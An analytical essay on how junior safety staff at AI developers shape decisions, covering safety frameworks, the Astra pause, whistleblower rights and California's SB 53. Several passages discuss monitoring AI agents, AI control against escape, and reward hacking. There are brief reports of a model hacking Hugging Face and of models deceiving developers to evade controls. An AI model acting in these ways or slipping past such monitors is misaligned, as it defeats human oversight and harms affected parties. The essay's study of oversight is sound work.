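# How Junior Safety Staff Influence Decisions Inside AI Developers Without Senior Sponsors

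## Who decides on safety at an AI developer, and where junior staff stand

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train large general-purpose AI models. All of them employ safety staff, who test what a new model can do, look for ways it could cause serious harm, and build safeguards against that harm. Very few of these staff have any say in whether the company goes on to train or release the model. That power belongs to a handful of executives and, above them, a board of directors.

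People disagree about how much junior staff can change, especially when no executive takes their side. Some think useful technical work is enough to get them a hearing. Others put more trust in formal channels and legal rights, or in staff acting together, and some think junior insiders can change almost nothing.

Here, "junior safety staff" means employees and fellows (researchers on fixed-term placements) who work on safety and have no authority to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release, whatever their age or fame. A celebrated scientist without that authority counts as junior.

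### Ranks and teams

AI developers have roughly four ranks of authority. Individual researchers and engineers run the experiments and write the code. A team lead decides what a small group works on but usually has no more say over a release than its members, so most team leads count as junior too. Executives control budgets and computing hardware and can approve or reject a training run. The board appoints the chief executive and can overrule the executives.

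Safety teams depend on research teams, which train the models, and product teams, which turn the models into products to sell. A safety researcher cannot test an unfinished model without access from the people training it, and a safeguard protects nobody until someone builds it into the product.

Safety work also moves within the organisation chart. OpenAI folded it back into research in July 2026, and its head of safety left at the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The article cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI then disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but its spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi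 Jain, the current head of safety, which is close to the arrangement the newspaper described.

There is a reasonable case for spreading safety work across product teams. Warnings filed with a central team can go ignored, and an analyst who sits with the engineers is closer to the model. The drawback, according to The Next Web, is that senior people in the teams that ship the product then decide what to do about a dangerous model. A junior researcher may therefore have to start by persuading someone whose schedule the warning would delay.

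### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and on who decides. Anthropic published the first in 2023. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, counts 11 other companies that have since published one.

Suppose that a researcher at OpenAI tests a model still in training, and the model finds a software flaw that nobody knew about and writes working code to exploit it. She proposes that all work on the model move to isolated machines until the company knows more. The path for her proposal runs through OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 2025. (OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.)

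The framework has two danger levels. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

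Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pre-set scores that indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. The researcher's finding enters the process through this report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attack testing by human experts or an outside evaluation.

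If safeguards are needed, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well it works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI commits the group to making recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A proposal to move all work on a model is therefore probably at a disadvantage to one that restricts a single tool.

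The steps so far only provide advice. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. This person can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them or order a different course.

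OpenAI has since added checkpoints. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to the public. This gives test results more chances to affect decisions. The advisory group's role sounds looser, though. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review the reports for every release in its scope.

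At Anthropic, the same finding would go through a different process. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), the central document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Internal subject matter experts assess the risks and write the draft. The company then asks staff for feedback, especially on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and usually asks trusted outsiders too. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with training and release.

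Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints members of the board. A junior researcher's written objection can therefore reach the top of the company, but normally only after the decision. The exception is when Anthropic goes ahead largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks, in which case the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report.

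Anthropic's staff see more of the final risk assessment than OpenAI's do. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted one. An OpenAI employee can request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. However, if Anthropic starts using a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report may examine that decision only in hindsight, although the company promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In the meantime, a worried researcher would need to convince the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive.

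Neither framework lets the person who made a proposal appeal the decision on it. Employees of both companies can report suspected breaches of their company's framework. OpenAI's employees can also raise concerns about how the company implements its framework, and Anthropic's have been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations since February 2026, according to the company's policy updates page (Anthropic 2026). But a researcher may think a decision is wrong even if it followed every rule. The board could reverse that decision, but neither framework gives her the right to make the board consider it.

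### The path in practice

OpenAI followed this path fairly closely with its Astra model in 2026. In early August, the company said Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused activities with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. A few weeks earlier, a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the executives had a recent example of what could go wrong.

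By 18 August, the measures had grown to include a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and OpenAI's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The formal finding followed on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, after more evaluations, that the model was its first to meet the Critical threshold.

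Executives acted on evidence without waiting for proof, which matters to anyone who hopes to influence such a decision. The written rule also gave them considerable discretion. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the same leaders who want the model make the final decision on safeguards.

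### What a sponsor supplies

A senior sponsor is a person with decision-making power who uses some of it to get another person's proposal adopted. The sponsor argues for the proposal in a meeting that the junior colleague may not attend, and loses standing if it turns out badly. A mentor gives advice, such as which result to put first, whom to show the draft, or when to let the matter drop. Giving advice takes some time but does not put the mentor's standing at risk. One person can do both, but an executive who praises a memo and forwards it without comment has not sponsored it.

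Most obviously, a sponsor can offer access to that meeting. The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders, so its members may well see a junior researcher's evidence without the researcher in the room.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. No individual researcher can commit that much of the company's compute. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for resourcing the framework. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether the policy gets enough resources.

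Staff time is harder to see from outside but may be as scarce. Anthropic says it keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, because some safety work needs collaboration, and at times sacrifices, from several parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. An executive can reassign a team to such work, whereas a researcher can only ask it for help.

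Finally, a sponsor protects the person who made a proposal if it proves unpopular. When OpenAI held up its training runs in August, many of its researchers could not do their work. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, explained that this would last until the runs met the new requirements: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). A junior engineer who delivered that message to colleagues would probably lose their goodwill.

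### Four kinds of influence

How much a researcher needs a sponsor depends on what she is trying to do. She needs the least permission for work she can do herself, such as writing a test or building a monitoring tool, which often fits within her existing job. Larger projects soon need more. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It finished the automated system for this in October, ahead of its target of January 2027, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Who first proposed the project, and at what rank, is unknown. The project had the company's support by the time it became a public goal, so it is not evidence of what a researcher can achieve alone.

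Junior staff can also influence decisions by supplying evidence, though its force depends on what the rules require in response. Anthropic's earlier policy had a binary trigger. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Under such a rule, a solid test result provides much of the argument for stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the trigger with more flexible responses, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It has also said that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

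*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, published by Axios, reports that outside reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. The reviewers worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action on AI risk, so their judgement is likely to be severe, but Anthropic's own documents support their finding about that company. When fewer test results automatically trigger a pause, a junior researcher's evidence depends more on the judgement of whoever reads it, and a sponsor becomes more useful.

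Changing a rule is a third kind of decision, and only a few people may propose it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second rulebook written to meet legal requirements, lists who may propose updates to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. A junior employee can draft new wording, but one of the people authorized to propose changes has to put it forward.

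Junior staff or outsiders do sometimes get a policy's wording changed. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company clarified both within about six weeks. Anthropic says neither edit significantly changed the substance.

Junior staff by definition lack the last kind of power, which is to stop a run or a release. They can get one stopped only by persuading someone who has that power.

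### Three questions for every case

A company's announcement that it has adopted a safety measure is little evidence of junior influence unless we also know who proposed the measure, their rank, who backed it, and what the company decided. A proposal is adopted when the company makes the proposed change, and overruled when someone with authority hears it and decides otherwise. A proposal that never reaches such a person is neither adopted nor overruled.

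Astra illustrates how often these answers are missing. The third question has an answer, because the company paused part of its work. On the second, Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, defended the stricter approach in public, but this is weaker evidence than support before the decision. The first question has no answer. When The Next Web wrote about the August decision, OpenAI had not said who made it or whether the idea came from a junior researcher or the chief executive.

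## The view that useful technical work earns influence

Some safety researchers think junior staff can change what a company does by producing safety measures that are ready to use and take few resources. A proposal to delay a launch has to go to an executive, but a colleague below that level may be able to accept a working tool that doesn't disrupt other work. If companies work like this, a researcher can get a good deal done without a sponsor.

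### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an independent organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even when nobody can be sure of their goals. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines an AI developer where ten employees are very worried about misalignment, the risk that the company's AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended, with catastrophic results. The company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take this danger seriously, and it is rushed and bad at putting safety measures in place. Shlegeris doesn't state the ten employees' rank, but they have little political capital and he mentions no executive ally, so they are a fair model of junior staff without a sponsor.

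He deliberately chose a bleak case. He defines a cautious developer as one that aims to keep the chance of its AI systems escaping in their first year of use below 1%, and below 5% even if the systems try fairly hard to get around the safeguards. He expects competition to make that standard unworkable. He also worries that too much safety planning assumes a responsible company with a comfortable lead, when some companies may have nothing more than ten worried employees.

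The imagined company is a "do-ocracy", where people who want something done mostly go ahead and do it. This gives the ten some freedom, but only as long as leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them. Shlegeris concludes that their measures must need little computing power (he sometimes pictures the ten having 3% of the company's total) and require very little work from colleagues, because the company will roll back anything that makes someone else's work harder. The ten can still run systems as complicated as they like inside their own team.

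Shlegeris thinks that on these terms ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from their company. Several commenters disagreed. One, whom the others call Zac, wrote that Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources" of such staff.

Commenters criticized the budget in the most detail. Ten people among roughly 1,000 researchers would get 1% of the computing power if the company divided it by headcount. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his figure to 3% argued that some of the team's projects, such as monitoring how staff use the company's models, are also useful for other reasons and so could attract more computing power. A commenter called Rohin lowered the 1% to about 0.3%, because the ten would not be doing the most computing-heavy work and the company presumably values their work less than that of other researchers. (He writes from experience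 at Google, so he is almost certainly Rohin Shah, who heads work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, at Google DeepMind.) Another commenter noted that 3% is probably more than the share OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and then failed to deliver.

The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but Rohin didn't think the difference mattered much, since a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder, since even asking a colleague for information is an imposition. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers leave a system alone once it barely works, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

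Rohin later allowed one exception. A team could monitor the company's own use of its models after the fact. This would burden some colleagues, but probably not much, especially if the same system produced analyses that the company wanted anyway. On this view, the ten can impose a small burden if they give something in return. This is weaker than Shlegeris's original claim, but it still leaves the ten with some work they can do.

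### Why a company leaves useful work undone

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, used to think roughly that a company would adopt a cheap and useful safety measure without any help from worried junior staff. He described changing his mind in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published in September 2025 as *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26*.

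Nanda now thinks that companies "are not efficient markets internally", and that he was badly wrong to assume that someone was already doing anything that would make the company money and that nobody would allow anything that wouldn't. In financial markets, many people work full time to find opportunities that others have missed, but a company generally has nobody who does this for the whole organisation. Machine learning staff also tend to fix current problems rather than future ones. Nanda finds this reasonable in many contexts, but some safety problems are subtle and take a long time to fix. As a result, some measures that nobody opposes, and that some people would welcome, will come very late or never unless a safety team takes them on.

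His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a company might well pay for safety work that improves its product. Nanda replied that the company would act once the problem became pressing, but in a hurry and without much interest in unproven methods. The standard fix, training the model on more examples of the right behaviour, often works, but Nanda expects it to fail against a model that deceives people. On his account, a safety team often makes a fix arrive earlier and work better, even where the company would eventually have acted anyway.

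### From a problem to a running check

A researcher without a sponsor does best to start from a problem that a decision-maker already has. Shah gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and released the following June. Google DeepMind at first didn't try to stop jailbreaks, because it didn't think its models were capable enough for misuse to matter much. Outside researchers kept showing that they could jailbreak the models, and took this as proof that the company was bad at controlling them. Once the models improved, the company began to work on defences, and Shah said it would "definitely use" research on them.

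Waiting for a disaster to make people care would be risky. Nanda prefers what he calls "managed crises", which safety frameworks can create. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early warning level for cyberattack capabilities, the company had already said it would have protections in place by a later threshold. Staff who wanted to build those protections suddenly found plenty of interest among colleagues. Safety frameworks help junior staff less where a company has loosened the commitments tied to a threshold, as several developers have.

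The next step is to gather evidence on the four things that Nanda says matter to the people who decide what goes into a frontier model: whether a technique solves the problem, what side effects it has, how much it adds to the cost of running the model, and how hard it is to put in place. Academic papers often skip the side effects. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000 sounds good in a paper, but on a product with 100 million requests a day, it would block 100,000 harmless ones.

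Shah adds delay to the list, since a check that runs before the user sees an answer makes every user wait. He advises researchers to bring either a solution or a way to measure the problem, and to use the simplest method that works. He says research that only improves understanding can be valuable, but the company is unlikely to use it soon. Nanda's own team has moved in this direction. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely in favour of work it can test on today's models.

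Evidence that a danger exists may persuade fewer people than evidence that a fix works. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about extreme risks from AI and ask what had changed their minds. As Shah remembers it, all but one of the answers named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as the arrival of GPT-4. This is discouraging for Shlegeris's ten, because he wants them, among other things, to build political will by demonstrating risks. However, the survey covered researchers rather than executives. A record of sober judgement probably helps too. Nanda wants his colleagues to say so when a claimed danger is scaremongering, so that people listen when they do raise an alarm.

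The researcher then has to build something that works. It is much easier to persuade a busy engineer to approve a finished code change ("Please accept my pull request") than to give up weeks of their time. Where the change goes also matters a lot, as Nanda illustrates with a hypothetical example. If his team found the part of Gemini that represents being ethical and wanted to turn it up, the extra computation would be tiny. But somebody would have to alter the highly optimised code that runs the model, and everyone else who relies on that code would have to work out whether the change affected them. A separate filter that reads only the model's finished text meets far less resistance.

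Shah describes the same difficulty in changing the model itself. Gemini is a single set of numbers that has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, from speed to the languages it speaks, and a change that improves safety can damage something unrelated. Filters outside the model are easier to update. He says his team knows what to do but has more trouble getting it done. Over the past year or two, it has increasingly wanted people who will "do the obvious thing and land it" rather than look for the ideal method and write a paper.

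Finished code has no effect until somebody decides to deploy it, and in a large company that person can be quite junior. Nanda says that decisions are sometimes made far down the organisation and move up when they are important or when people disagree. The decision on a measure that nobody objects to can therefore stay at a level where the researcher knows the person making it. This is probably the best argument for keeping the burden of a measure low. It also helps to find colleagues who want the same tool, even for reasons that have little to do with safety.

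However, this route still involves senior sponsors. Nanda says the vast majority of people who affect safety at Google DeepMind do so by supporting a few senior colleagues who deal with the rest of the company. Shah calls his role advisory. If he thinks a launch is a mistake, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she takes the recommendation one level higher.

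Neither Shah nor Nanda claims the power to stop a release, so both are junior in the sense used here. But they have a route to someone with influence, at a company that has had an AGI safety team since before Shah joined. They are well placed to describe how technical work gets adopted there, but can tell us much less about a company where the person in Dragan's job doesn't care.

Finally, someone has to maintain the tool. Checks break as models and products change, and a broken check annoys people who never asked for it. If the safety team does the repairs, colleagues have less reason to remove the check, but repairs take up a small team's time. If each check needs half of an engineer's time, a team of ten maintaining 20 checks has no time to build another.

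### The same check at two prices

In an invented example, a company spends $100 million a month on computing, including $10 million on AI agents that write code for its staff. A safety researcher wants to check the agents' work for signs of harmful behavior.

In the cheap version, a small model reads the agents' logs overnight. In the expensive version, a large model reads every action before it takes effect and holds any it flags until a person approves them. The agents take 50,000 actions a day, and the check flags 1% of them. At three minutes each, those 500 approvals take 25 hours, which is a day's work for about three people.

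| | Overnight check | Check with approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Added running cost of the agents | 1% ($100,000 a month) | 20% ($2 million a month) |
| Share of the company's computing budget | 0.1% | 2% |
| Staff needed to run it | One safety engineer | About three full-time reviewers, plus engineers |
| What colleagues have to do | Share the logs | Wait whenever the check flags an action |
| Needs an executive | Probably not | Yes |

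With Shlegeris's imagined 3% budget, the team could pay for either version, although the expensive one would take two-thirds of it. With Rohin's 0.3%, it could afford only the overnight check. But the approval step needs an executive under both budgets, because a safety researcher can't assign three reviewers or make engineers across the company wait for them. Adding an approval step to the overnight check would create the same problem, so colleagues' time matters more than computing power in this example.

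The cheap version may also become expensive. If the agents grew to use half the company's computing budget, the overnight check would cost $500,000 a month, or 0.5% of that budget. That is more than Rohin's whole allowance, so the researcher would have to ask for money after all.

Companies do sometimes accept the higher price, as OpenAI did with its new monitoring, but that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

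Commenters on Shlegeris's post gave reasons why even the overnight check might fail. The company might keep its teams apart, so the safety engineer never gets the logs. Managers might decide that people worried about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Leadership might also move its most advanced work to a small trusted group that the ten know nothing about. Rohin thought the first problem could arise without bad intent, because information flows poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people. The engineer would then have to go round asking for access, which is the sort of imposition the plan was meant to avoid.

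### Whether cheap measures are the important ones

With the overnight check, if an agent leaks the company's code at midnight, the safety engineer finds out in the morning. The approval step might have prevented the leak. Measures adopted without a sponsor tend not to interrupt anybody, but it is hard to stop a dangerous action without an interruption. The measures that are easiest to get adopted may therefore be among the least important.

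Shlegeris can reply that his imagined company would otherwise have no check at all. An agent that misbehaves once may do so again, and a record of the first attempt gives people a chance to stop the second. This is a good reply when the first failure is survivable, but it doesn't work for a single act that nobody can undo.

A more ambitious reply is that adopting one easy measure makes the next one easier. Nanda would like people at every developer to monitor models' written reasoning for "reward hacking", where a model gets a high score in training by cheating at its task. Developers have a commercial reason to want this, because a model that cheats is a worse product. Once the monitoring is running, staff can also use it to look for more dangerous behaviour. They can more easily persuade colleagues to add to a tool they already use than to accept a new one.

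In the invented example, six months of overnight checks would show how often the check raises false alarms and how many flagged actions were harmful, which would make a proposal for an approval step much stronger. An executive would still have to agree to the proposal, and might point to the overnight check as a reason to do nothing more. I think the foothold argument is right about small extensions to an existing tool but much less convincing about the step from watching a model to stopping it.

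### Working inside a developer or outside it

This view also gives technical researchers a reason to take a job at a developer. Nanda argues that a company's own safety team can get a technique into its models much more easily than outsiders can. Insiders can work on the models directly, and they know which tests the decision-makers trust, including some that aren't public. An outsider has to produce work convincing enough that the safety team will spend its own time developing it. Shah goes further and calls company safety teams "probably the biggest force" for making AI systems safe at a technical level. He was encouraging people to apply for jobs when he said this, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight, but it fits with his account of how hard it is to get any change into Gemini.

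Useful ideas can also come from outside the company. When Wiblin asked which external research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control, which means keeping an AI system from causing serious harm even if it tries to. The company already planned to monitor its models, and Redwood contributed a way to compare monitoring methods by how safe and how useful they are. Outsiders can also choose their projects more freely, a point Wiblin attributed to Beth Barnes, a researcher he had interviewed earlier. Barnes also doubted that technical people who join a company to steer its decisions usually have the skills or the time for it. Nanda thought there was some truth in that.

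Shlegeris expects many more worried people outside his imagined company than inside it, and wants those outside to help the ten inside. They can develop low-budget techniques now, in a form that another company can adopt. If one careless company is far ahead, he suggests that more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize research the leader can use over making their own products safer. If several companies are equally advanced, staff at the careless one should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave research for the wider world to others.

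An extra safety researcher probably adds most where there are few already. A reply under the post, apparently by Shlegeris, makes an exception of Anthropic because many people there would try to put reasonable measures in place anyway. Nanda is more cautious about sending people to less safety-minded companies. He thinks that some could have a big impact there but that many would have little. To succeed, they would need experience of getting things done in organisations and would have to be comfortable working with people they disagree with on important questions. They would also need to keep their own views when everyone around them thinks differently, which Nanda says he finds hard.

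In the comments, Rohin similarly thought ten AGI safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, but could imagine a carefully chosen group achieving something. The reply conceded that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is unusual among safety researchers. So even defenders of this view don't expect good engineering to be enough unless someone on the team can handle office politics.

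## The view that influence must rest on formal channels and legal rights

Useful technical work gets a researcher a hearing only while somebody wants what she has to offer. If she thinks the company is about to do something dangerous and her manager disagrees, a better monitoring tool won't settle the disagreement. Advocates of formal rights start from such disagreements. They want her to be able to take her warning past her manager, to the board or to a government, and they want a law that stops the company from punishing her for it.

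### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this case in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It starts from how much AI developers know that outsiders don't, such as what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies have only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and the signatories don't believe that special forms of corporate governance are enough to change that. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.

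Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may be the party that is failing to act. Ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal activity, and no law yet covers many of the risks that worry the signatories. A researcher who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon may have no broken law to point to, unlike an accountant who reports faked invoices, even though the danger is much greater.

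The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not use contracts to forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by holding back pay or shares that a person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
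3. It will support open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the same recipients or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories attach conditions to the fourth principle, which might otherwise sound like a licence to leak. They accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they want staff to remain free to go to the public.

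In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, defines a trade secret as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to replicate it. He defines confidential information as anything the company hasn't made public, including internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give it no competitive advantage. An employee could therefore reveal that the company skipped a safety test without revealing how to build the model. Saunders wants concerns to be handled "in a way that doesn't require trusting the company" to deal with them alone.

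The letter doesn't give anyone's rank, and it names no serving executive as a supporter. Its three endorsers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are eminent computer scientists with no power over a release at either company. All four signatories who then worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The only current employee of either company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has also argued at length for getting safety measures adopted by making them useful and easy to adopt. He evidently doesn't think staff must choose between the two approaches.

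The gap in the law that the signatories described was still a problem two years later. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body about it. They think it unclear whether any law would have protected this person. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger only when they come from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports that someone broke the law.

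### What companies promise their own staff

A company can meet many of the letter's demands without waiting for a law. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* is open to employees, interns, agents, the company's "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to it, so a contractor who tests a model for two months can use it. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include unsafe model behaviour and inadequate safeguards. The person raising it doesn't need to show that the company broke a law or that many people might die. This definition addresses much of the signatories' complaint about what staff may report.

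The policy looks weaker on who receives the report. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute with the person reporting. Transformer also criticizes the policy for giving little detail on protections, which matter because OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and people who lose their jobs may lose large future payouts. A legal team has some reason to take warnings seriously, since its members know what ignoring one could cost the company in court, but its duty is to the company rather than to the person reporting.

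Outsiders know less about Anthropic's system. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the company had no public whistleblower policy in November 2025, although its website listed three main channels for employees to report AI safety concerns, with confidentiality protections. In its answers to the institute's survey, Anthropic gave more detail about who could use the policy and how it protected them from retaliation, and said it planned to publish more soon. Confidentiality protects employees less than anonymity does, because someone at the company knows who made the report and promises not to share the name.

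The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that Google DeepMind answered the same survey by pointing to Google's public code of conduct and saying that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. A safety researcher considering a job there can read the code but not the internal policies.

In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, listed Meta among the developers with no published whistleblowing policy, along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral, and named OpenAI as the only exception. Without a published policy, nobody outside Meta can check who receives a report, whether the sender can stay anonymous or what the company must do next. The list may have shrunk since, especially as Anthropic had promised to publish more.

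Companies haven't always welcomed requests for this information. The AI Whistleblower Initiative attributes OpenAI's decision to publish to revelations about its non-disparagement agreements. Another company, which The Information doesn't name, sent the nonprofit a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign for published policies.

A company can rewrite even a generous policy. Several developers have already loosened the commitments in their safety frameworks, and a company could do the same to a promise about how it treats critics. This is the main reason supporters of formal rights want them in law.

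### Whom California's law protects

California was the first American state to act, with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and has stricter rules for "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and OpenAI was the only large one. Other companies have probably qualified since.

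An older law lets any employee in California report what she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law, and SB 53 adds to the violations she can report. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

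Staff can therefore report a company to a government for breaking some of its own promises. For example, an engineer on any team can report that her company skipped a test its safety framework requires. This also means that junior staff lose more when a company loosens its framework, because they can no longer report it for breaking a promise it has removed.

SB 53 treats a danger that breaks no law differently. Only a "covered employee" has protection for reporting one, which the text published by FindLaw, a legal reference site, defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include:

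- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

It isn't clear how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that anyone in information security could count, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. On a narrow reading, it might cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most staff whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. Companies often use contractors to red-team models, but the law doesn't cover contractors unless they can persuade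 a court that they are really employees. It also doesn't cover staff whose employment contracts aren't governed by California law, which probably includes most of Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

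The imaginary OpenAI researcher, whose test shows that a model can find and exploit an unknown software flaw, is very likely a covered employee because she assesses models for a living. The law protects her report if she fears that the model will launch a billion-dollar attack on its own, but probably not if she fears that criminals will direct the model through the same attack, because a human would be in charge. Twenty separate attacks causing $100 million in damage each wouldn't count either, since no single incident reaches the threshold. She also couldn't include the fall in a victim's share price, because lost equity value is not property damage under the law, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* shows.

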